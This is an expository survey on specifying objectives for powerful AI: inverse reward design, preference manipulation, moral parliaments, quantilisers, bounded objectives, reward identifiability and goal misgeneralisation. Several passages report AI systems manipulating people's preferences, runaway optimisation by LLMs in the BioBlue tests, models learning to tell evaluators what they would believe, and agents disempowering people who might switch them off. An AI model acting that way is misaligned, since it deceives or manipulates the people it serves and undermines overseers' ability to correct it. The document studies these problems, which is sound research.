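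"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every kind of ground in training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot using inverse reward design usually went to a target that both sensors recognised.

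Harder versions gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square instead of a label. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used these numbers directly. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

These were small simulations without human designers, and the method works only if one of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. The cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, a machine that refused to build hedonium because nobody had thought of it might also refuse to use a new vaccine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested asking the designer in such cases, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares several ways of being cautious, such as considering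 the worst case for each step or for a whole route. Both methods still need a candidate reward close to the true one.

### Preferences that the optimiser can change

A machine can make people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them and want more if he did. Judged by his wishes at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. A machine that maximises the sum of these scores therefore does better by converting him if it can expose him at least three times.

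Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a person's preferences would be easier to satisfy in the long run once changed, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them. Short-term planning isn't safe either, because it can favour clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.

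| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| Those held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those held at the start | People may get stuck with early views, or end up in lives they hate |
| Those people would have had without the machine | It cannot help them to develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
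| Those held at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the machine can do nothing |
| Those held now, ignoring the future | It can still influence people badly, and is less useful |
| Those of one "correct" self | Someone must decide which self is correct |
| Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | Often the machine can do nothing |

Optimising for people's initial preferences can fail, even though it seems safe, as a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows. Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would make him unhappy. A machine that serves this wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. Coherent extrapolated volition, which privileges one "correct" self, has a similar problem, because satisfying that self's wishes can turn someone into a different self.

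The last row is close to the cautious rule in inverse reward design. Under it, the band could stop storing food only if another option scored at least as well in every column. But the machine would have to leave Bob alone, because Bob the believer and Bob the sceptic disagree about conspiracy theories.

Knowing more about people's preferences would not solve this, because the analysis already assumes that the machine knows them perfectly. Carroll and colleagues note that influence with the same mathematical structure as Bob's conversion can seem desirable in a different story. For example, a student might dislike classical music until a teacher makes her listen to it. Calling one change education and the other manipulation requires a moral judgment that isn't in the preferences. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without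 a theory of how to tell the two apart.

### Deprivation and disagreement

People can also learn to want less because they have little. A girl whose village has never sent girls to school may say she doesn't want to go. A machine that served her present preferences would leave her at home, and one that measured satisfaction might record no loss. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made this problem central to their criticism of preference-based views of welfare, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites them both.

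Asking what someone would want if she knew more helps if she has wrong beliefs about school. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to oppression or addiction even when a person has the facts right. Economists sometimes correct for this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that we need a view about human flourishing to decide what to remove. This is a serious problem for the claim that using preferences as the objective avoids committing to a theory of welfare. It avoids much of that commitment, but we still need a view about what is good for people whose circumstances have shaped their wishes badly.

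Different people's preferences also conflict. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a machine must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if it always prefers what everybody prefers, and if its preferences and theirs follow the standard axioms of rational choice. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because we should choose as if we were equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights require comparing how much different people want things, which is as hard as comparing their happiness.

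Developers often train language models on many people's judgments of which answer is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which uses how people rank options and ignores how strongly they feel. A mild preference held by many people can then defeat a strong one held by a few. The judgments may also reflect what people enjoy rather than what they think a model should do. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think it should write them.

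Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about what matters but only a proxy for it. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for instance, would admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, help with hard choices without making them for the person, and refuse to harm others. In 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* repeated the criticism that current training treats preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

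This approach seems right for the many limited systems that people use every day, and people can probably agree on rules for an assistant more easily than on a ranking of all possible futures. It is less useful for deciding what a single very powerful optimiser should pursue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly reply that nobody should build one, since its developers would have little incentive to make it impartial and it would concentrate enormous power. Where people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards they would hypothetically agree on, but then someone has to predict that agreement, as with coherent extrapolated volition.

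### Protecting the power to choose

Another option is to give people more power to get what they want, without working out what that is. One measure of this power, called empowerment, is how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing computer code. The assistant learns to write only the text that is easy to predict, leaving the important design decisions to the programmer. This suits a narrow task, but a powerful optimiser could exploit the measure. For example, a panel of ten switches, each controlling its own lamp, has 1,024 possible patterns and so gives its owner 10 bits, while a choice between eight careers gives only 3.

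*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measure people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Both combine this ability across people and over time in a way meant to be fair, and the 2025 proposal is meant to make machines follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. This objective should help the girl whose village has no school for her. It should also help Bob, since a machine would have less reason to make him easier to please. But somebody still has to decide which possible goals count, because otherwise lighting lamps in a particular pattern could count as much as raising a child.

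Having more options also doesn't ensure that people use them well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, treats values as something each person must discover for themselves. It counts people as disempowered when their judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. Someone who lets an assistant make every decision could have more options than ever and still be disempowered in this sense.

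## The case against maximising any single objective

A powerful machine would not produce good results by maximising fitness, happiness or population. We could change how the machine uses these objectives instead of looking for a better one. It could stay uncertain about which of several objectives is right, or pursue an objective only up to a point.

### From impossible rankings to uncertain ones

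Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. Such theorems often rest on judgments that form a cycle. In the Repugnant Conclusion, for example, adding people with barely good lives to a small, happy future seems to make it no worse, and equalising everyone's welfare then seems to make it better, yet the resulting large, drab future seems worse than the original. A complete and consistent ranking has to reject one of these three judgments. Eckersley thinks nobody knows which one, so a machine that makes high-stakes decisions shouldn't act as if the answer were known.

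He considers two ways of building in this doubt. One is an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The machine has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. The judgments about adding and levelling together imply that the drab future is better than the happy one, so it can't leave only that comparison open.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgments, so the probabilities of contradicting each one must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a circle of *n* judgments, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

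Eckersley doesn't think learning from human feedback solves the problem, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same cycles. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't solve it either, because a rate that looks sensible for today's population would give the average almost no influence once technology allowed a much larger population. He adds that smaller systems already face these conflicts. For example, software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time has to trade length of life against quality of life.

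The step from the impossibility theorems to uncertainty can be challenged, because someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can have a complete and consistent ranking. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one contested view into a machine while people disagree so much. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the disagreement rather than the theorems.

Uncertainty also leaves open what the machine should do. Eckersley's suggestions include waiting, asking a person and searching for a clearly better option, and he admits that none is ideal. Suppose the band in the opening example thinks genes, happiness and population are equally likely to be the right objective. Storing food beats each of the three extreme options in two of the three columns, so it has a two-thirds chance of being better than any given one of them. But it isn't the best option in any column. One of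 Eckersley's rules is to choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. A machine following it would never store food, and would choose each extreme a third of the time. Another rule is to act only when one option is clearly ahead and otherwise to ask for supervision. That rule works better here, because the three extremes tie and the machine would ask.

Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could cover many cases. People who might switch a machine off threaten whatever objective it turns out to have, and people also use land and energy, which are useful for spreading genes, increasing happiness and growing the population.

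### A parliament of objectives

Bostrom (2009) suggested treating moral theories like parties in a parliament, though he called this a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can have them believe, while bargaining, that an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. This belief gives even a majority a reason to make concessions.

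Suppose the band's parliament has ten delegates each for fitness, happiness and population. Each delegate cares only about their own column and judges a gamble by its expected score there. If every party votes for its favourite, each favourite has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each party can expect (10 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 4.3. Storing food would give each party only 3, so nobody proposes it. A delegate then proposes a medium-sized, fairly happy settlement with a small gene bank, which would score 4.5 in every column. All three parties prefer this to the lottery and vote for it.

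A machine that maximised the average of the three columns would bank genes instead of choosing that compromise, scoring an average of about 4.7. Newberry and Ord see this as a general weakness of weighted averages, which tend to favour options that are excellent on one view and terrible on another.

The deal has to be binding, because if the other two parties kept to it, the fitness delegates could vote for gene banks instead and expect about 6.3. The parliament also doesn't prevent extremes when one party is large. With 18 of the 30 delegates, the happiness party could expect 6.6 from the lottery, so it would refuse the compromise and win the vote, and the band would get bliss for a few.

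An advantage of the parliament is that a theory gets no extra delegates because its stakes are enormous. If we weighted theories by probability and added up their verdicts, a theory on which 10³⁸ lives were at stake could outweigh all the others even if it was very unlikely to be true, whereas in the parliament it would have hardly any votes.

The disadvantage of a parliament is that its choices can be inconsistent. Suppose three equal parties rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. It would disappear if the parliament settled every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. Eckersley's claim that parliaments don't escape the impossibility theorems seems too strong for this version,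 because the theorems assume a consistent ranking, which a parliament may not have. But inconsistent choices would still be a concern in a powerful machine.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted set

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed limiting how hard a machine pursues its objective, whatever that objective is. Her quantiliser, published in 2016, starts with a trusted set of actions, such as those a person might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the objective, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

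Suppose that people planning the band's future would propose bliss for a few once in 10,000 times, and that this plan ranks highest for happiness. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1% of plans. Bliss for a few makes up 1% of those, so the quantiliser chooses it 1% of the time.

A quantiliser can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted set, so the expected loss from its choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected loss from picking from the whole set. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a factor of 10 for *q* = 0.1 and 100 for *q* = 0.01. The designers don't need to know the losses, provided that none is negative. Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best of the methods that limit losses in this way.

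The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted set is. If 2% of the ordinary plans in it were disasters with very high scores, the top 1% could all be disasters. A trusted set is also hardest to find in new conditions, where we need it most. For example, nobody knows what ordinary, safe behaviour would be in a world with billions of digital minds.

Repeated choices are another problem. If a machine makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was in the trusted set. The machine could choose among whole sequences instead, but then its designers would need a trusted set of long plans.

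A machine that only needs a good enough score might build a maximiser to make sure it gets one. MIRI answers that a quantiliser, which picks at random from the higher-scoring actions in a trusted set, can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser counts as bizarre behaviour. But if people routinely let powerful AI systems make their decisions, the trusted set will include that behaviour.

### Targets instead of maximums

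Designers can also put the limit into the objective itself by giving it a target range, so that the score is highest inside the range and falls on either side. Health depends on body temperature in this way, since 37°C is healthy and 47°C is fatal. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, recommends such objectives for biological needs and diminishing returns for things like money, so that more is always better but matters less and less. If the band accepted any score from 3 to 6 in each column, storing food would be the only one of the original six options to pass in all three.

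Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can follow objectives like these. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four tasks and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current quantities and its reward as text. The first task was to keep a single quantity at a target while random changes pushed it up or down, and the second was to do this for two independent quantities. The third was to harvest food without exhausting the supply, and the fourth was to divide a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns.

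Both models mostly met the single target. In the food task, one model took too little and the other took too much but never used up the supply. The models did worse on the tasks with two quantities, as some runs show.

| Task | Model | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | 3 above one target and 10,978 above the other |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | 5 above one target and 227 above the other |
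| Two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,076 of one and 154 of the other |
| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | 125 of one and 1,105 of the other |
| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 659 of one and 571 of the other |

The failures often followed a good start. In the second run, the model kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before it began to overshoot. In the third, it first split the harvest 3 to 7, but from step 11 it took ten units of one good and none of the other. The rewards correctly fell when a quantity rose above its target, so they did not cause the failures.

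Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures and don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. The models succeeded to the end in some runs, and the hint to balance the goods helped considerably.

One possible explanation is that models fall back on maximising a single quantity. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suspect that developers may encourage this by simply adding up different rewards during training, which can make it worthwhile to concentrate on one. They also suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions. Copying seems the better explanation for the first run in the table, where the model took 15 units, then 20, then 25, and had reached 325 by step 99, because this looks more like continuing a number pattern than trying to get as much as possible. Both models are small and date from 2024,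 so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But they illustrate that a system may not pursue a bounded objective even when that objective is stated and correctly rewarded.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with a large family of proxies. Each proxy is a requirement with a way of scoring errors, a range of situations where it applies, and a threshold for acceptable error. They aim to minimise the chance that the system violates a randomly chosen requirement. Once the system meets a requirement, it gains nothing by doing better on it.

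Suppose developers train a self-driving car to predict what human drivers would do. One model predicts slightly better than another on wide roads but is much more likely to hit a rare hazard. Because hazards are rare, this model can have the better average score. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement with its own threshold, good predictions on wide roads can't make up for failing it.

Developers would also keep some requirements out of training and use them as a test. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1 and a system violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that, with 120 new requirements and 35 new examples for each, the system would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. These numbers don't depend on how complicated the system is, but the developers have to finish it before they test it. If they use the results to choose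 between systems, they need new requirements for the next test.

The 5% of requirements that the system may still violate could include the most important ones. A system might do well on income, life expectancy and reported happiness while putting people into experience machines against their will. The test requirements also come from the same source as the training requirements. If nobody has thought of hedonium, it probably won't appear in either, just as lava was missing from Alice's reward function. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate the requirements, but warn that it might share the blind spots of the system it tests.

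They also describe a way to train for many requirements at once. A series of models is trained, each giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models did badly on, and one is then picked at random for each action. They prove that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, though a particular model in it may not. The proof assumes that each round of training works well enough and that a single model could meet all the requirements by some margin.

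Arrhenius's theorems show that appealing requirements can conflict, which is a reason to doubt that a single model can meet them all. But the theorems concern rankings of every possible population, and the requirements for more realistic decisions may be compatible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not establish how many requirements a system must train on before it will also meet requirements it has not seen. Their results are all mathematical, and they report no experiments.

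### Lost value and competition

If the band chose one of the three extreme options at random, its expected score would be about 4.3 on whichever objective turned out to be right, compared with 3 for the cautious choice of storing food. If the scores measured how good each outcome really was, storing food would be a mistake. To defend it, we have to argue that low-scoring outcomes are worse than their scores indicate, or that the extreme options are hard to undo. The second reason is often convincing. The band can store food this year and still build a settlement next year, but if it turns itself into a few blissful people, it may be unable to change back.

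Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed supports this reply, but it justifies only temporary caution. A permanent limit could prevent most of the welfare the future might contain, so someone who holds the total view would have good reason to object to it.

Competition could also lead companies to drop the limits. A company whose trading system picks at random from the top 1% of strategies will probably make less money than a rival whose system picks the best one. Customers sometimes want the limit, as with the car that has to avoid hazards, but they have much less reason to want it when the damage falls on other people. MIRI gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its owner might profit greatly. Limits on such systems would have to come from rules that bind all the competitors, and those are hard to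 agree on and enforce.

### Whether a mixture is only another objective

A score that combines fitness, happiness and population takes all three into account, but it is still a single objective, and maximising it can still lead to an extreme. The simple average ranks gene banks above storing food, and so does the sum of the square roots of the scores (6.0 against 5.2), even though square roots give diminishing returns. Storing food scores higher only if the returns diminish much faster. For example, if each column contributes −1 divided by its score, storing food gets −1.0 and gene banks get −1.1.

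A target range is a single objective in this sense, and so is a list of requirements if the machine adds up how many it meets. They are safer because many ordinary outcomes can get the top score, so a more extreme outcome scores no higher. Quantilisers and parliaments are different because neither simply picks the outcome with the highest score. A quantiliser's choice depends on the trusted set and on chance, and a parliament may not have a consistent ranking.

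Giving a machine an objective it can fully achieve may not be enough to make it stop. Bostrom worried that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep using resources to check its count. Eckersley thinks designers could probably prevent this by rounding the machine's estimate of its chance of success, or by applying a small penalty for each further action. The penalty would also have to cover the actions of any machines it builds, or it could avoid the penalty by having them do the checking.

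## Can behaviour show which objective is being pursued?

A machine that serves people's wishes has to infer them mainly from people's behaviour, and developers have to rely mainly on a machine's behaviour to find out which objective it has learned. How much behaviour reveals depends on the setting.

Suppose the band in the opening example is equally likely to be pursuing fitness, happiness or population. We watch it choose twenty times between idling, foraging and storing food, and it stores food every time. Under each objective, the probability of storing food was 0.9 for each choice. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each objective by the probability of the observed choices under that objective, then rescales the results to add up to one. The multiplier is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, for all three, so the probability of each objective stays at one third.

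Then the band learns how to build the crowded settlement, and builds it. Suppose a band pursuing population would build it with probability 0.9, and a band pursuing either of the other two objectives would build it with probability 0.1. The probability that the band is pursuing population rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. A second, equally informative choice would raise it to 0.98.

Familiar choices would provide some evidence if their probabilities differed slightly between objectives. But if storing food had a probability of 0.90 under the population objective and 0.89 under the others, the band would have to store food about 197 times in a row to provide as much evidence as its one decision to build.

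The calculation works only if the list of objectives includes the right one. If the band just likes large buildings, and we didn't think of that, we would still conclude that it was probably pursuing population. We also have to know how reliably the band acts on its objective, because the 0.9 and 0.1 came from that.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard version, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and the probability that an action takes it from one state to another is known. A reward gives every state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but discounts the reward at each later step by a further factor of *γ*, which is between 0 and 1. The observer sees the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and tries to work out the reward.

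Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. Let *V* be the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every alternative action,

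expected *V* after the policy's action ≥ expected *V* after the alternative

For example, suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between a hut and an orchard, and it always goes to the orchard and stays there. The condition then requires only that the orchard's reward is at least as high as the hut's. The rewards for the orchard and the hut could be 1 and 0, or 100 and 99. They could even both be 0, because every action would then be equally good.

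### Changes that never alter the best policy

Some of this ambiguity would remain however many environments we tried. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found another change with this property, which applies when rewards depend on moves between states. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

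*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose *γ* is 0.9, a granary has a potential of 10 and a field has a potential of 0. Walking from the field to the granary now adds 9 to the reward, and walking back subtracts 10. The return trip comes one step later, so the 10 is discounted to 9 and the two changes cancel. Staying in the granary subtracts 1 at every step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The changes therefore add up to zero for every plan that starts in the field, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

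This is the only kind of addition that preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to observers who have certain kinds of knowledge about those probabilities.

All these rewards lead to the same choices, so we can predict what the agent will do without knowing which one it has. But the difference can matter a good deal for welfare. These models assume that the agent goes on for ever, so adding 5 to the reward of every state does not change its behaviour. The total view, however, depends on which lives are above zero, and we could not tell that even from a complete record of the agent's choices, unless one of the states was death and we assumed that death counted as zero.

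### What different environments reveal

Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they give the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount. They prove that rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Behaviour therefore cannot determine a reward's scale or the constant added to it, but they consider this no more important than the choice between dollars and cents. Any other ambiguity about the reward comes from having seen too few environments, and more experiments can remove it.

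In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or another square, *y*, is also rewarding but less so. Moving the walls can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose *γ* is 0.8. If the agent leaves *y* for *x* when *x* is four steps away, *y* must be worth at most 51% as much as *x*. If, in another maze, the agent goes to *y* and stays there when *y* is four steps away and *x* is eleven steps away in the opposite direction, *y* must be worth at least 21% as much as *x*.

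An experimenter with complete control over the environment can do far better. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs of states in a knockout contest. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. If it is indifferent between storing food for certain and a gamble with a 22% chance of the best state and a 78% chance of the worst, then the value it places on storing food lies 22% of the way from the worst to the best. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 20 experiments, because each can test many states at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

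The result requires an agent that always chooses optimally and whose reward varies. The observer must see what the agent would do in every state, and the experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any state with any probability. In the last gamble, the band would actually become a few blissful people or live in a crowded settlement.

Most experimenters can choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh recommend picking, at each step, the environment that would rule out the most remaining candidate rewards in the worst case, and they prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. When the observer saw only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method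 they tried.

### Separating present rewards from future ones

Real agents make mistakes, which can be evidence of their objectives. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and *λ* measures how random their choices are.

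If *λ* is 1, someone who works on 90% of days and rests on the other 10% must have a *Q* for working that is 2.2 higher than for resting. That difference could come from enjoying the work, from expecting to be paid, or from any mixture of the two. Once the pay stops, working and resting lead to the same future. If the person then works only half the time, the whole difference came from the pay.

Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment always leaves this ambiguity. Choose any value *v* for each state. Exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed policy:

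reward for action *a* in state *s* = *λ* log(probability of *a* in *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × (expected *v* after *a*)

With 3 states and 2 actions, for instance, there are 6 rewards to find. The probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only 3 independent numbers, which leaves 3 of the rewards undetermined.

Policies from two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if the same reward fits both policies and the environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. The test for this assigns each state two numbers, *w* for the first environment and *w*′ for the second. For every state and action, the first environment's result is *w* at the current state minus *γ* times the expected *w* at the next step, using that environment's discount *γ* and transition probabilities. The second environment's result is calculated in the same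 way from *w*′, using its own discount and transition probabilities. The environments are value-distinguishing if the two results can match for every state and action only when *w* or *w*′ is the same number for every state.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if one set of potentials in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward. In practice, the two environments also have to differ enough, because if they almost fail the condition, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

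A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. On the last day, an agent has no later days to consider, so its choices reveal more about immediate rewards. This works if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the value of each final state. The agent must also be able to reach every state from the starting state in the same number of steps, arriving one step before the deadline. Its possible sequences of actions must divide its discounted time between the states in as many linearly independent ways as there are states.

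These results all assume that the observer knows *λ*. If *λ* were 2 instead of 1, the difference in *Q* for the person who works on 90% of days would be 4.4 instead of 2.2. The same behaviour can therefore come from a mild preference in a careful person or a strong preference in an erratic one.

### When the agent may be irrational

People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know a person's mistakes can attribute almost any objective to that person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

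The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Other pairs of planner and reward also fit. The band might be a rational agent that loves storing food, or an agent that hates storing food and always does the opposite of what it wants.

More environments don't necessarily help, since a planner could make different mistakes in each. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs add only a few instructions to it, whereas a realistic account of human biases adds many. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing, so the perverse version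 of a realistic account is nearly as simple as the original. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer was very short.

This undermines the conclusion about the settlement. Suppose that in unfamiliar settings the band is as likely to act against its objective as to serve it. Building then has a probability of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 under each objective, so the probability of each objective stays at one third. If we were sure that the band wanted one of the three things, its twenty familiar choices would be good evidence that it acts sensibly about food. But people can be sensible about food and bad at reasoning about very large numbers, and the settings that best distinguish the objectives may also be the ones where people make the most mistakes.

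The problem is worse for someone who wants to help than for someone who only wants to predict. The rational and perverse accounts predict the same behaviour from the band, but one implies giving it more food stores and the other implies taking them away. A wrong choice could do great harm, because any policy a helper might adopt is at least half as bad as the worst case under some possible reward.

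Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that observation can't supply, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them. For example, almost everyone would assume that a beginner who loses at chess was trying to win. Inverse reward design relies on a similar assumption about how well designers choose their rules. These assumptions are reasonable, but least secure for machines, whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

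### What training leaves undecided

Training selects a machine by its behaviour, so the same ambiguity arises. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The designers reward light. A machine whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing the button will both press it as often as possible, so they will score equally in training.

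The data contain enough information to tell the two goals apart. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, when the lamp comes on, so it must be for the light. Someone studying the record could work this out, but training evaluates only the machine's output, which is the same under either goal. More generally, if a hundred objectives fit the training environment equally well, the machine could learn any of the ninety-nine wrong ones.

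Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation exactly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and call it goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every set of conditions used in training. The objectives diverge substantially if, under some possible conditions, every optimal policy for the second is very bad for the first.

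The band's first three options are ambiguous between average happiness and population, since storing food is the only best choice for both. With all six options, the two objectives diverge substantially, because the settlement is best for population but scores 1 out of 10 for happiness. The definition of ambiguity requires both objectives to have the same set of best policies. If foraging and storing food tied for best under one objective, but only storing food was best under the other, the environment would not count as ambiguous, although watching the band store food would still not reveal which objective it had.

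Friedl and colleagues then prove that training may produce a machine that competently pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. The proof assumes that the training method could produce any machine that acts optimally in training, and that the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad result, which also depends on which solutions a real training method favours.

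Asking the machine which objective it is pursuing would not avoid the problem, because its answers are behaviour too. Friedl and colleagues imagine training a machine to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the machine could learn to report either what is true or what the engineer would believe, and these differ for code that would fool the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal machine will reproduce them. A machine trained on people's ratings of its answers could similarly learn to describe whatever objective its raters would find most convincing.

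### Experiments on learned goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to play simple video games, then changed one feature that had always accompanied the reward.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
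| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through the levels, so they had kept their skills. In the last game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Collecting every key had made sense while keys were scarce, but now it wasted time. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the on-screen key icons that showed how many keys it was carrying.

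The yellow gem case differs slightly from the others because the agent had seen only yellow lines, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Whether its choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

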